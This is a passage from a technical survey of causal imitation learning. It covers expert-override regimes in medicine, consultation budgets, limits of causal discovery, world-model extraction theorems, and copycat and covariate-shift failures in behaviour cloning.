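The counterfactual agent learns from observed rewards, which a pure imitation learner lacks. If the reward were reversed, the recorded states and actions would stay the same, as in the drone model, but the physician would be right every time and reversing her decisions would be the worst policy.

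A learner without rewards can safely use the intended action only by carrying it out. In the drone example, a car that could read the driver's intention would score 1 by obeying it, although no policy based on the footage can beat one half. However, the driver would still be driving the car. If the driver takes over only sometimes, the car does better at those moments, but this requires an attentive driver and a way to read the intention in time.

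The rewards also have to measure what the expert is trying to achieve. Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the agent and the expert share a reward, so their result doesn't address obedience to a person whose preferences the system must infer.

### Consulting the expert on a budget

Asking a physician about every patient defeats much of the purpose of automation. Zhang and Bareinboim describe a trade-off between optimality and autonomy, where autonomy means acting without the expert's judgement. They propose a hybrid agent that consults the expert for at most a fraction δ of its time and otherwise acts autonomously.

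Let φ(x, m, s, x′) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action x in mode m, when the state is s and the expert intends x′. Mode 1 means that it consults the expert, and mode 0 that it does not. Let R(x, s, x′) be the expected reward. The agent maximises

Σ R(x, s, x′) · φ(x, m, s, x′)

under the usual requirement that the φ values fit the way states and intentions follow one another, and three further constraints:

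- Budget: the sum of φ over mode 1 is at most δ times the sum over both modes.
- No peeking: in mode 0, the proportions in which the agent picks its actions in a given state are the same for every x′.
- No foresight: the probability of consulting the expert depends on the state alone, and is also the same for every x′.

Without the last constraint, the agent could learn the answer before deciding whether to ask. The first constraint is linear, but the other two involve ratios of the unknowns, so an easy linear program becomes a polynomial one that takes specialised methods to solve.

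In the physician example, the budgets led to these cumulative rewards:

| Time allowed for consultation | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| None (full autonomy) | 12,162 |
| δ = 0.1 | 13,023 |
| δ = 0.5 | 15,580 |
| δ = 0.9 | 18,736 |
| Always | 19,650 |

The reward rises almost in proportion to the budget. The agent gets 11% of the possible gain at δ = 0.1, 46% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.9. This is because a consultation in this example raises the expected reward by 0.3 whatever the patient's corticosteroid level, so the agent can't save its questions for the cases where they matter most. If the expert's hidden knowledge mattered in only a tenth of states, and the agent could recognise those states, a budget of 0.1 might be enough for the full gain.

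The agent exceeded its smaller budgets, spending 12% of its time in consultation at δ = 0.1 and 34% at δ = 0.3. This may be because the constraint gives less weight to later visits.

### Learning when to override from ordinary medical data

*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) studies single decisions, such as whether to admit a patient to intensive care. A conventional optimal rule uses only the recorded patient data L, while the paper's "superoptimal" rule also uses the treatment A that the doctor intends. One way to learn the superoptimal rule is to ask doctors for their decisions and then replace those decisions with random ones, but a hospital may refuse to do this. The paper shows that this experiment isn't necessary when there are two possible treatments.

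Suppose the doctor intends treatment a, and let b be the alternative. Patients for whom the doctor intends b receive b under both policies, so they make no difference to the comparison, and

E[Y | L] − E[Y_b | L] = P(A = a | L) · ( E[Y_a | A = a, L] − E[Y_b | A = a, L] )

The bracket on the right is the benefit of following the doctor, and it has the same sign as the left side. The hospital therefore needs only two averages for patients with the same recorded data, their average outcome when doctors decide and the average outcome they would have if all of them received b. The system should follow the doctor if the first is at least as high as the second, and override the doctor otherwise. In the physician example, the averages for a low corticosteroid level are 0.25 and 0.55, so the system should override.

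Medical records provide the first average, and a conventional randomised trial on the same population provides the second. Nobody has to record intentions during the trial. A single trial would also work if it assigned one group to intensive care, one to ordinary care and one to whatever the doctor prefers. *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2025) uses superoptimal rules to derive new results for cases where the data only narrow the effects down to a range.

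For each type of patient, the superoptimal rule reduces to one of three instructions: apply the conventional rule, do what the doctor intends, or do the opposite. Stensrud and colleagues regard the last as a sign that something is wrong with current practice. Their example comes from the 19th century, when doctors sent women to elite teaching hospitals if they expected complications. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that these women died more often of puerperal fever. A superoptimal rule would have sent some of them elsewhere. Semmelweis found that they were dying because doctors came from autopsies and operated with unwashed hands. Once the cause is known, it is better to remove it than to keep reversing the doctors' admission decisions.

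The guarantee assumes that the averages are exact. A rule estimated from limited data can do worse than the doctors it overrides, as Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing the patients by intention also makes each group smaller and each estimate less precise.

### What these experiments cannot measure

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can collect data from. Researchers had long thought that collecting such data was impossible, because a person can't both take and not take a drug. The paper's main assumption is that each patient, or each play of a slot machine, can go through any given causal process only once. An experimenter can record which treatment a doctor intends to give and then observe the result of a different one, because deciding and treating are separate processes. But nobody can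 observe the results of both treatments in the same patient under the same conditions.

A counterfactual agent can work within this limit because it needs only averages, but the hospital cannot find out how many individual patients an override harmed. In the physician example with S = 0, following her decision succeeds 25% of the time and reversing it fails 15% of the time. The proportion of patients who did badly under the reversal but would have done well under her decision could be anything from 0% to 15%, and collecting more of the same data would not narrow that range.

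Raghavan and Bareinboim also describe experiments that change how one part of a system perceives a variable. To test whether an automated speeding-ticket system penalises red cars, auditors could digitally recolour the cars in its footage. The real colour still affects how people drive as usual, but the ticketing system receives the altered colour. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) examines what else can be calculated once such data are available.

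*Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2026) lets a learner choose among actions of this kind. In its clinical example, a physician hears a patient's symptoms in the patient's own words while an AI tool receives an edited version, and both assessments affect the treatment. The best combination of descriptions is at least as good as the best ordinary intervention, which gives both of them the same description. Some combinations are impossible. If the physician also read the tool's score, for example, the tool would have to run twice on the same patient, once on the original description for the physician and once on the edited one for the final decision. Park and Lee's method needs the full causal diagram to rule out such cases, while the casino and physician methods need only the intention and the reward.

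### Experts who know they may be overridden

The dominance result assumes that experts keep deciding as they did when the agent learned to interpret them. Stensrud and colleagues warn that this may change when people know that an algorithm uses their intentions. Suppose the physician realises her mistake from the hospital's results and starts choosing the better treatment. An agent that still reverses her choices would now succeed in 25% of visits with a low corticosteroid level and 15% of those with a high one. The experimental agent would still succeed in 55% and 45%, because its policy never depended on her. A physician who wants a patient to have the drug might also learn to tell the agent that she intends to withhold it.

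Intentions are more likely to remain stable when the algorithm agrees with the expert, since a doctor who hears that the current approach is best has no reason to change it. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the agent overrides the expert most. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have done had they not seen the study, but this works only if doctors can answer accurately. An agent that kept learning from rewards could detect that the reversals had stopped working, but only after some patients had received the worse treatment.

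Asking also has a drawback that the budget δ does not capture. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) that people have little incentive to state an intention, or even think about it, if they can't act on it. Answers may become less reliable after the system has repeatedly contradicted them. According to the paper, nobody has yet run a trial that records preferences at every stage of a treatment while an algorithm assigns it.

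Their alternative, an initiation regime, hands control from the doctor to the algorithm once. The doctor's decisions take effect until the algorithm first departs from them. From then on, the algorithm decides alone, using the patient's history and the doctor's intentions recorded up to that point. The handover time can differ between patients. Since initiation regimes can also hand over at the start or never, the best one does at least as well as the doctor alone and the algorithm alone.

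After the handover, however, the system can no longer use anything new the doctor notices. In the physician example, the best initiation regime would earn an expected reward of 0.85 or 0.75 by reversing her first decision, then 0.55 or 0.45 per visit without her. Zhang and Bareinboim's agent would keep earning 0.85 or 0.75 per visit for as long as she was willing to answer. An initiation regime makes more sense when the doctor's early decisions reveal something lasting about the patient. Laurendeau and colleagues apply it to chronic back pain, where patients receive a first treatment and then a second three months later. The 630-patient trial they use did not record what the physicians would have recommended, so they combine it with hypothetical observational data on 1,000 more patients.

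All these guarantees require the algorithm to make the final decision, which many hospitals would not accept. Stensrud and colleagues also describe a version that leaves the decision to the doctor. The system displays its recommendation for each treatment the doctor might intend, so the doctor can compare these with their intended treatment without disclosing it. If the doctor may disregard the recommendation, the guarantee no longer holds, and the doctor and algorithm together may do worse than one of them alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone and people assisted by the algorithm. The assisted people performed best in only 16.

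## Can the causal model be learned from the expert's behaviour?

An engineer can use a causal diagram to find out what a learner may safely copy, but someone has to draw the diagram first. Bareinboim and colleagues still describe causal imitation as combining demonstrations with qualitative knowledge in the form of a diagram, and Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also relies on one. A learner might be able to work out the causal model from the demonstrations, since they show how the expert and the world interact.

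How feasible this is depends on how much of the model the learner needs. The full SCM includes every function and the distribution of the background factors. Applying the π-backdoor criterion requires only the diagram. A learner that observes everything the expert used needs even less, just a list of the direct causes of the expert's action. By Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues, it can safely clone from those causes if no hidden common cause affects the action.

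A learner cannot work out the whole diagram from the recordings, because they do not contain the reward and so provide no direct evidence about the arrows into it. At best, the learner could discover how the recorded variables are related.

### What observation alone can settle

Suppose the recordings from the dashboard example contain only the brake indicator, B, and the driver's braking, A. Each is on half the time, and the two agree in 90% of cases. At least three diagrams fit these data:

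| Diagram | How the data could arise | Chance of braking if someone switches the indicator on |
|---|---|---|
| B → A | The driver does what the indicator shows 90% of the time | 0.9 |
| A → B | The indicator shows what the driver does 90% of the time | 0.5 |
| A ↔ B | Driver and indicator each respond correctly to a hidden hazard about 95% of the time | 0.5 |

More recordings would make the estimate of the 90% more precise but would not help us choose among the three. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the joint distribution of two variables is not enough to determine the direction of the arrow between them without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. Usually only one direction then fits, although linear functions with Gaussian noise are an exception.

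Timing also narrows the possible causal models. If the recording captures the indicator's state just before the driver acts, the action cannot have caused that reading. But the learner still can't tell whether the driver used the indicator to decide what to do or whether something earlier affected both the indicator and the action.

With three or more variables, independence tests rule out some diagrams. If X and Y are related but become independent once W is known, the data fit the chains X → W → Y and X ← W ← Y and the fork X ← W → Y, but not the collider X → W ← Y. Diagrams that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. Without hidden common causes, two diagrams belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected. The PC algorithm, a standard discovery method,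 returns such a class instead of a single diagram.

FCI, a related algorithm, allows for hidden common causes and returns a partial ancestral graph. Each end of a connection in this graph carries a mark. An arrowhead means the variable at that end does not cause the other variable, and a tail means it does, directly or indirectly. A circle means it does in some diagrams in the class but not in others.

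Consider a simplified ant maze in which the recordings contain the position Z, the compass reading W and the movement X, and Z and W are unrelated. Given enough data, FCI would return

Z ∘→ X ←∘ W

The circle at W means the graph does not show whether the expert used the compass or a hidden variable affected both the compass and the movement. Tagor and colleagues built their maze so that a hidden variable affects both. The graph also omits the wind's effect on whether the ant reaches its goal, and that effect makes the compass harmful.

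### The causal hierarchy theorem

In 2022, Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved the causal hierarchy theorem, a general limit on learning causal models from observations. The hierarchy has three levels of question: what one would observe, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in the same case under a different action. For almost every SCM, another SCM produces exactly the same observations but implies a different answer to some question about interventions. A randomly chosen SCM has probability zero of being an exception.

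The theorem implies that observations alone usually can't answer every such question, so the missing knowledge has to come from assumptions or experiments. Some questions can still be answered from observational data when a diagram is given, as when the front-door formula gives the effect of an action. The neural SCM in Zhang and colleagues' tests also needs such knowledge, since the engineer must supply its diagram.

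Likewise, even unlimited experiments usually don't determine the counterfactuals, so they leave the full SCM undetermined. This is why the hospital in the earlier example can't count the patients its overrides harmed. Matching an expert's reward doesn't require knowing the full SCM, so we can focus the rest of the search on the diagram and the causes of the action.

### Why expert recordings are difficult data

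Discovery methods that use independence tests assume faithfulness, meaning variables are independent only when the diagram implies it. The drone example violates this assumption. The driver's action is X = Z ⊕ ¬L, so Z directly causes X, but X and Z are independent in the footage because the tail light L cancels the effect. The PC algorithm would therefore omit the arrow between them.

De Haan and colleagues found a more common violation in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The learner sees the position and velocity, which the expert used, and the previous action, which it did not. In their diagram, an input causes the current action only if it still provides information about that action once the previous state and action are known. They measured this information in bits:

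| Input | Information about the action | Information once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the last column, the expert's action appears to have no causes. In this task, the previous state and action completely determine the current position and velocity, so once the past is known, the two true causes add no information. The previous action is part of that past, so its true value in the last column is zero, and the 0.027 must be estimation error.

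Many tasks have this problem. De Haan and colleagues mention a goal that stays the same throughout an episode. The expert acts on the goal at every step, but the goal's current value gives no information beyond its previous value. They conclude that the learner has to intervene to find the causes.

### One policy for every candidate diagram

De Haan and colleagues try to find only the causes of the expert's action, and they assume that the learner observes all of them. Each of the n inputs either is a cause or isn't, which gives 2^n candidate diagrams. They write a candidate as a list G of n zeros and ones and train a single network f for all of them:

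π_G(x) = f( x ⊙ G, G )

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, which sets every excluded input to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish an excluded input from one whose value is zero. Training is ordinary cloning with a randomly drawn G, so the finished network contains a clone for every candidate.

Prediction error on the recordings is a poor way to choose among these clones, because a clone that uses the brake indicator may predict the expert best. De Haan and colleagues therefore use interventions. They prove that a faithful model has the same arrows into the action as the expert if it correctly predicts how the expert would respond to every forced setting of the inputs. For example, switching the indicator on and off would not change when the expert brakes.

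If an expert is available to answer questions, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It acts with a mixture of the clones and records the states it reaches.
2. It selects the states in which the clones disagree most.
3. It asks the expert what to do in those states.
4. It favours the candidates whose clones agree best with the answers.

Otherwise, the learner uses trial runs:

1. It draws a candidate G and lets its clone act for a whole episode.
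2. It records the total reward.
3. It fits a linear regression that predicts the total reward from the entries of G.
4. It makes inputs with higher weights more likely in the next draw, and repeats the process.

The regression needs only one weight per input plus a constant, even though 30 inputs allow more than a billion candidate causal models. For video games, de Haan and colleagues first compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers with a neural network trained to give each number a separate meaning.

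### How well the interventions worked

With trial runs, the learner found the correct causes in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After tens of episodes, its reward approached that of a clone trained without the misleading input. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The trial runs also closed the gap in the video games Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, compared with clones trained on the same compressed images. In Pong, the learner chose the inputs that represented the ball and paddles and rejected those that represented the number displaying the previous action.

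Expert queries also identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, but only partly closed the gap in reward. This approach used far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. Expert queries did not help in the video games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the reward.

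These results show that interventions can reveal what an expert used, but the more successful method relied on a reward. That method needs only the total reward for each episode, and an engineer may be able to score a whole drive without being able to write down a rule for good driving. The scores would still add information that the demonstrations do not contain.

De Haan and colleagues also tried to infer likely diagrams from the recordings before intervening. This gave the learner a better starting point in MountainCar but made little difference in Hopper, so most of the useful evidence came from the interventions. The method is also harder to apply when the inputs mix causes with irrelevant information. When they scrambled the MountainCar inputs, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

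*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) disputes the need to separate the inputs this way. Its method learns a causal graph of the observations and the action at a single time step, and assumes that each observed dimension always describes the same component of the scene. The graph can help a robot ignore irrelevant observations, but it does not include the reward, so an engineer can't use it to check the π-backdoor criterion.

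### Comparing several environments

Recordings of the expert in different places can sometimes replace experiments. If a robot learns from an expert who works in several rooms with different lighting, the relation between the lighting and the expert's actions may change from room to room, while the relation between the objects and the actions stays the same. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) uses this difference to learn which information the expert relied on, without querying the expert, doing trial runs or observing a reward.

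They assume that each observation combines a shared state s, which contains the causes of the action, with noise η that behaves differently in each environment. The learner must observe everything that influenced the expert. It also needs recordings from at least two environments that differ in the noise but have the same distribution of s. Their method, ICIL, then works as follows:

1. One network extracts s from each observation, and a separate network for each environment extracts η.
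2. A classifier tries to guess the environment from s, and the first network learns to make this impossible.
3. Further training makes s and η predict the next observation together while keeping them independent of each other.
4. The policy clones the expert from s alone. It also receives a penalty for actions that, according to the learned model, lead to observations unlike the expert's.

The researchers tested ICIL on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, where the action was whether to put a patient on a ventilator. They added an artificial marker that matched the doctors' decision with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. Taken literally, this means that doing the opposite of the marker would match the doctors' decision 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 20% of the time in the test. ICIL agreed with the doctors in 85.5%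 of test cases, compared with 78.3% for behaviour cloning and 79.4% for the next-best method. The experiment did not measure whether patients did well.

ICIL also outperformed the other methods in four simulated control tasks. In three of them, the researchers added copies of some state variables. They multiplied the copies by 1 or 2 in the training environments and by a random number between −1 and 1 in the test. The learner had to ignore these copies and use the originals.

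Comparing environments helps only if the misleading relation changes between them. The brake indicator works the same way in every car, so recordings from ten cities would not show that the driver ignores it. Recordings from a car with a broken indicator would be more informative. Differences between environments can also mislead ICIL. If one hospital treats sicker patients, severity helps the classifier identify the hospital, so ICIL may discard severity even though doctors rely on it. Bica and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the distribution of s is the same in every environment.

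Hidden variables cause a further problem. If drivers respond to a tail light that the learner can't see, P(x | z) may vary with local traffic patterns, even if Z is a true cause and all the drivers follow the same rule. Bica and colleagues therefore assume no hidden confounders and do not provide error bounds for new environments.

### What a highly adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses well after a large enough range of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from its choices.

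A small example shows how. An agent earns 1 point for correctly guessing whether the road is icy, and we want to know whether frost on the windscreen causes ice on the road. The agent can see neither. We tell it that with probability q someone has sprayed frost on the windscreen, and that otherwise someone has cleared the road of ice. Let p be the probability of ice after the spraying. The agent should guess "icy" when

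q · p > 1/2

If the agent switches to "icy" at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. We can repeat the test with someone scraping the frost off instead of spraying it on. If the agent switches at the same point, the frost has no effect on the ice.

The general proof also uses the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. These reveal the diagram and the probabilities for all direct and indirect causes of the reward, including causes the agent never observes. If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after such interventions.

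This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent's choices under all those interventions are much richer data than ordinary observations. The proof requires the following conditions:

- The agent performs well under every mixture of local interventions, meaning changes to a variable that do not depend on the other variables.
- The person reconstructing the model knows the reward function.
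- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the reward. This excludes most driving and robotics tasks, although Richens and Everitt expect that one could relax the condition.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the environment. They vary the agent's goals rather than the environment. The model they recover consists of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

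For example, one could offer an agent two ways to succeed and require it to choose one with its first action. It can bet that action a in state s will lead to s′ in at most k of its next m attempts, or that it will do so in more than k. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so one can estimate the transition probability from the value of k at which the agent changes its bet. If it switches near k = 30 when m = 100, the probability is about 0.3.

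Their theorem covers goals with up to n steps. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in a transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 when n = 51 and 0.0105 when n = 5,001, so the guarantee is precise only if the agent can handle very long goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

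The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely, that its transition probabilities are fixed, and that every state can be reached from every other. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can't recover any information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next step.

Even a perfect set of transition probabilities doesn't determine the whole causal diagram. If two variables change within the same time step, the probabilities are usually consistent with an arrow between them in either direction. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

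### Why ordinary demonstrations reveal much less

Both theorems show that someone could extract a model from an expert by testing the expert under enough conditions, but demonstrations from one environment usually show only one task under one set of conditions. A driver may know what would happen if the brake indicator failed, but recordings in which it always works don't show how the driver would respond.

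Good performance in one environment doesn't prove that the expert has a causal model. A driver who has memorised a suitable action for every familiar situation can produce the same recordings as one who understands the road. The two drivers would act differently if conditions changed, but the learner never sees them in those conditions.

The learner also lacks the knowledge about goals that both methods need. Richens and colleagues infer the model from a policy and its goals. They compare this with planning, which finds a policy from a model and a goal, and with IRL, which finds the goal from a policy and a model. An imitation learner has recordings of a policy but knows neither the reward nor the full causal model, so it has too little information to infer either one.

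Hidden information widens the gap. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables when it can't observe its whole environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem allows hidden variables, but only if we can see how the agent responds to interventions on them. In the drone example, we would have to change the tail light independently of the traffic and record what the driver does.

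### How a missing arrow turns a guarantee into a failure

A learner may do without an exact diagram if small mistakes have small effects. But one missing arrow can be enough to invalidate the guarantee. Suppose one of two lanes is closed, and a driver hears on the radio which one is open, U. The driver chooses that lane, X, and the car ends up in it, W. The reward Y is 1 if the car is in the open lane. U is a fair coin, and

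X = U

W = X

Y = U ⊕ ¬W

These equations come from Zhang and colleagues' front-door example. An engineer who does not know about the radio draws X → W → Y without the double-headed arrow between X and Y. In this diagram, the empty set satisfies the π-backdoor criterion, so the theorem guarantees that a clone choosing each lane half the time will match the driver. In fact, the driver always scores 1, while the clone scores 0.5 on average.

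The recordings do not reveal the mistake. The driver uses each lane half the time, and W always equals X, which is consistent with the engineer's diagram. Recording the driver's rewards would not help either, because a reward that is always 1 also fits the diagram. The mistake can be detected only when someone other than the driver chooses the lane and we observe the reward.

Some mistakes are easier to detect. In the car-horn example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, an engineer might forget that the side traffic affects the horn and conclude that the learner needs only the front and rear views, when it also needs the side view. A few test drives with a side camera would reveal the mistake, because the side view helps predict the driver's action even when the other two views are known.

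Adding an unnecessary arrow is safer than leaving out a real one. An arrow only allows one variable to affect another, so a diagram with extra arrows still covers the true SCM. If the learner passes the π-backdoor test in the larger diagram, the guarantee holds. However, the extra arrows may cause the test to rule out imitation that would have worked.

### Working with an incomplete diagram

An engineer who can't decide between several diagrams could look for a set of inputs that satisfies the criterion in all of them. A clone that uses this set matches the expert whichever diagram is right. In the ant maze, for example, the engineer wouldn't need to know why the ant's position matters if position belonged in the input set under every plausible explanation.

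Sometimes no such set exists. Suppose a hidden variable L affects the action X and a recorded variable W, and the engineer is considering two diagrams:

- X ← L → W → Y, in which the learner has to use W.
- X ← L → W ← U → Y, in which the learner has to ignore W.

The relation between X and W can be the same in both diagrams, so the engineer can't tell from the expert's behaviour which one is right. Combining the arrows from both into one diagram doesn't help, because that diagram has no π-backdoor set. The engineer has to find out how W is related to the reward.

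Tagor and colleagues also reduce how much the engineer needs to know. They assume that the causal structure is the same at every time step and that hidden influences reach back at most k steps, so the engineer needs a diagram of only k + 1 steps, even if the task lasts thousands. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked well, while most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps. The engineer still has to know which arrows the diagram contains.

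### What would settle the question

For a particular task, the most useful evidence comes from experiments that distinguish between the remaining diagrams. Disconnecting the brake indicator would show whether the driver uses it. To test whether the tail light affects driving quality other than through the driver's response, someone would have to vary the light while holding the driver's action fixed, and score the result. The first experiment requires only the expert's actions, but the second also requires a measure of the reward.

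A convincing test of any learning method would use environments with known SCMs, such as the mazes that Tagor and colleagues built, but hide their diagrams from the learner. Researchers could vary the number of recordings, environments, expert queries and scored trial runs, then change the wind and compare each method with a learner that has the correct diagram. De Haan and colleagues and Bica and colleagues tested learners that observed everything the expert used, while Tagor and colleagues included hidden variables but supplied the diagram. A method that succeeded with hidden variables and no diagram would be strong evidence that a learner can acquire the necessary causal knowledge without engineers providing it. The causal hierarchy theorem gives good reason to expect that such a method would need more than recordings from a single environment.

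## Is hidden information the cause of failure, and can tests reveal it?

A clone can accurately predict the expert's actions on recordings it never trained on and still act badly. One explanation is that the expert responded to hidden information, which the learner can't see. The clone then copies the wrong behaviour from the first step, even on roads that are well covered in its training data. The other explanation is covariate shift, in which a small mistake takes the clone somewhere the expert never went, so no recording shows what to do there. An engineer needs to know which problem a clone has, because fixing one often doesn't fix the other.

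### How small errors compound

Suppose a clone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a wrong action at each step while it stays on the expert's route, and that every action after its first mistake is also wrong. It would average about 5 wrong actions over 100 steps and about 19 over 200. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong actions because the clone has more chances to make a first mistake and more steps left after it. A learner that recovered immediately would average 0.1 wrong actions over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

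Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, who introduced DAgger, proved general bounds of this kind on how many steps, out of T, the learner acts differently from the expert. If a clone errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, the expected number of such steps can be as high as T²ε. It is only Tε if the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it visits itself. DAgger aims for this lower number by asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner visits.

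### The argument that nothing is hidden

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that covariate shift explains the failures that de Haan and colleagues call causal confusion. In their example, a car learns to stop at a yellow light. The driver's previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, so the learner relies on it. Once the car brakes by mistake, that action leads it to brake again.

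The input and the action are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the learner observed everything that influenced the expert, so the two are equal. With unlimited data that cover every situation, and a policy flexible enough to fit them, cloning would recover the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame too little data or too limited a policy. They distinguish three regimes:

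| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Do the recordings cover the states the learner reaches? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Yes, since it can act like the expert | More data and a flexible policy |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only thinly | Recordings plus a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | The expert's answers during practice |

In the Goldilocks regime, the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Plain cloning then takes at most TCε or T²ε wrong actions, whichever is smaller. With T = 1,000 steps, an error rate ε of 0.001 and C = 5, the limit is 5 wrong actions, whereas T²ε would be 1,000 and guarantee nothing, because there are only 1,000 steps. The ALICE family of algorithms reduces the bound to about Tε. One version runs the learner in a simulator, estimates how much more often it visits each recorded state than the expert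 did, and gives more weight in the next round of training to the states it visits more often.

The paper has no experiment in which ALICE beats cloning, because cloning already did well on the standard benchmarks. With 25 recordings, clones scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah against the expert's 4,487, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. They did worst on Ant, with 3,353 against 4,186, but the scores there varied widely. Spencer and colleagues also got reasonable results when they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation and different kinds of policy. They conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see on real robots.

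The two sides agree more than their terminology suggests. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues also guarantees that cloning works when nothing relevant is hidden, and Spencer and colleagues accept that a true hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data. The two sides still disagree about how many real failures involve a hidden confounder.

### Copycats and cars that will not restart

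*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the yellow-light problem in learners that see several recent observations. In their example, a car waits at a red light for 50 frames and then drives for 50. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts 98 of the 99 actions after the first correctly, but a car that starts at the red light under this policy never moves. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect this copycat problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can recover past actions from its inputs.

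To detect it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's behaviour and once on the clone's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six simulated robot tasks. The error on the clone's actions was about a third of the error on the expert's in HalfCheetah, and less than a thirtieth in Humanoid. Clones that were more predictable relative to their expert tended to earn less reward, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to run.

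Removing the older observations stops the copying, but a single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Wen and colleagues try to keep the useful part of the history. One network, the encoder, compresses the observations into a code e, from which the policy predicts the next action a_t. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action a_{t−1} from e and a_t. The encoder learns to make this prediction harder by increasing the uncertainty H(a_{t−1} | e, a_t). Because the adversary is given a_t, the encoder isn't penalized for keeping information about the past action that also helps predict the next one. The method uses only recordings, and the paper reports significant improvements in a variety of tasks.

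Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the same failure in CARLA, a driving simulator. A stopped car in the recordings usually stays stopped, so their clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The clones stopped too often and had difficulty restarting, which the paper calls the inertia problem. As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would depend less on the speedometer. They found that adding demonstrations helped less and less, and could even make driving worse in new surroundings. Their explanation is that most of the extra data shows ordinary driving, so rare events remain rare.

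Neither study shows whether hidden information caused the failures. In both, the learner saw less than the expert. The robot clones received partial observations, and the driving expert was a program with information about the scene that its clones lacked. A car may fail to restart because it copies its own past behaviour, or because it lacks the expert's information about the traffic. Codevilla and colleagues also found large differences between clones trained on the same data from different random starting points, so comparing two single clones provides little evidence.

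### What unlimited data do not cure

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) removes one possible cause of failure by generating fresh demonstrations throughout training. A scripted expert moves simulated blocks and other objects with a robot arm. It imitates human demonstrators by smoothly following a random plan and sometimes making and correcting mistakes. The clones receive the positions of everything directly, so poor vision can't explain their failures.

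Clones that chose one action at a time from the current state almost always failed on two tasks, although they never ran out of data. Giving them 25 recent states lowered the training loss but could make their behaviour worse. Park and Levine consider causal confusion and covariate shift as explanations but do not decide between them. Clones did much better when they chose 25 actions at once and carried them out without checking the state in between, a practice called action chunking.

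The expert's plan is an expert-only variable, and it causes part of the trouble. When the expert drew a new plan at every step, the gap between one action at a time and 25 at once shrank but did not disappear. But this kind of hidden variable should not harm a learner with a long enough memory. Like the driver's mood in the earlier two-action example, the plan affects only what the expert does, so a learner that copied the exact probability of each action given everything so far would match the expert. The longer history lowered the loss but still did harm, which suggests that small errors in an otherwise suitable policy were growing.

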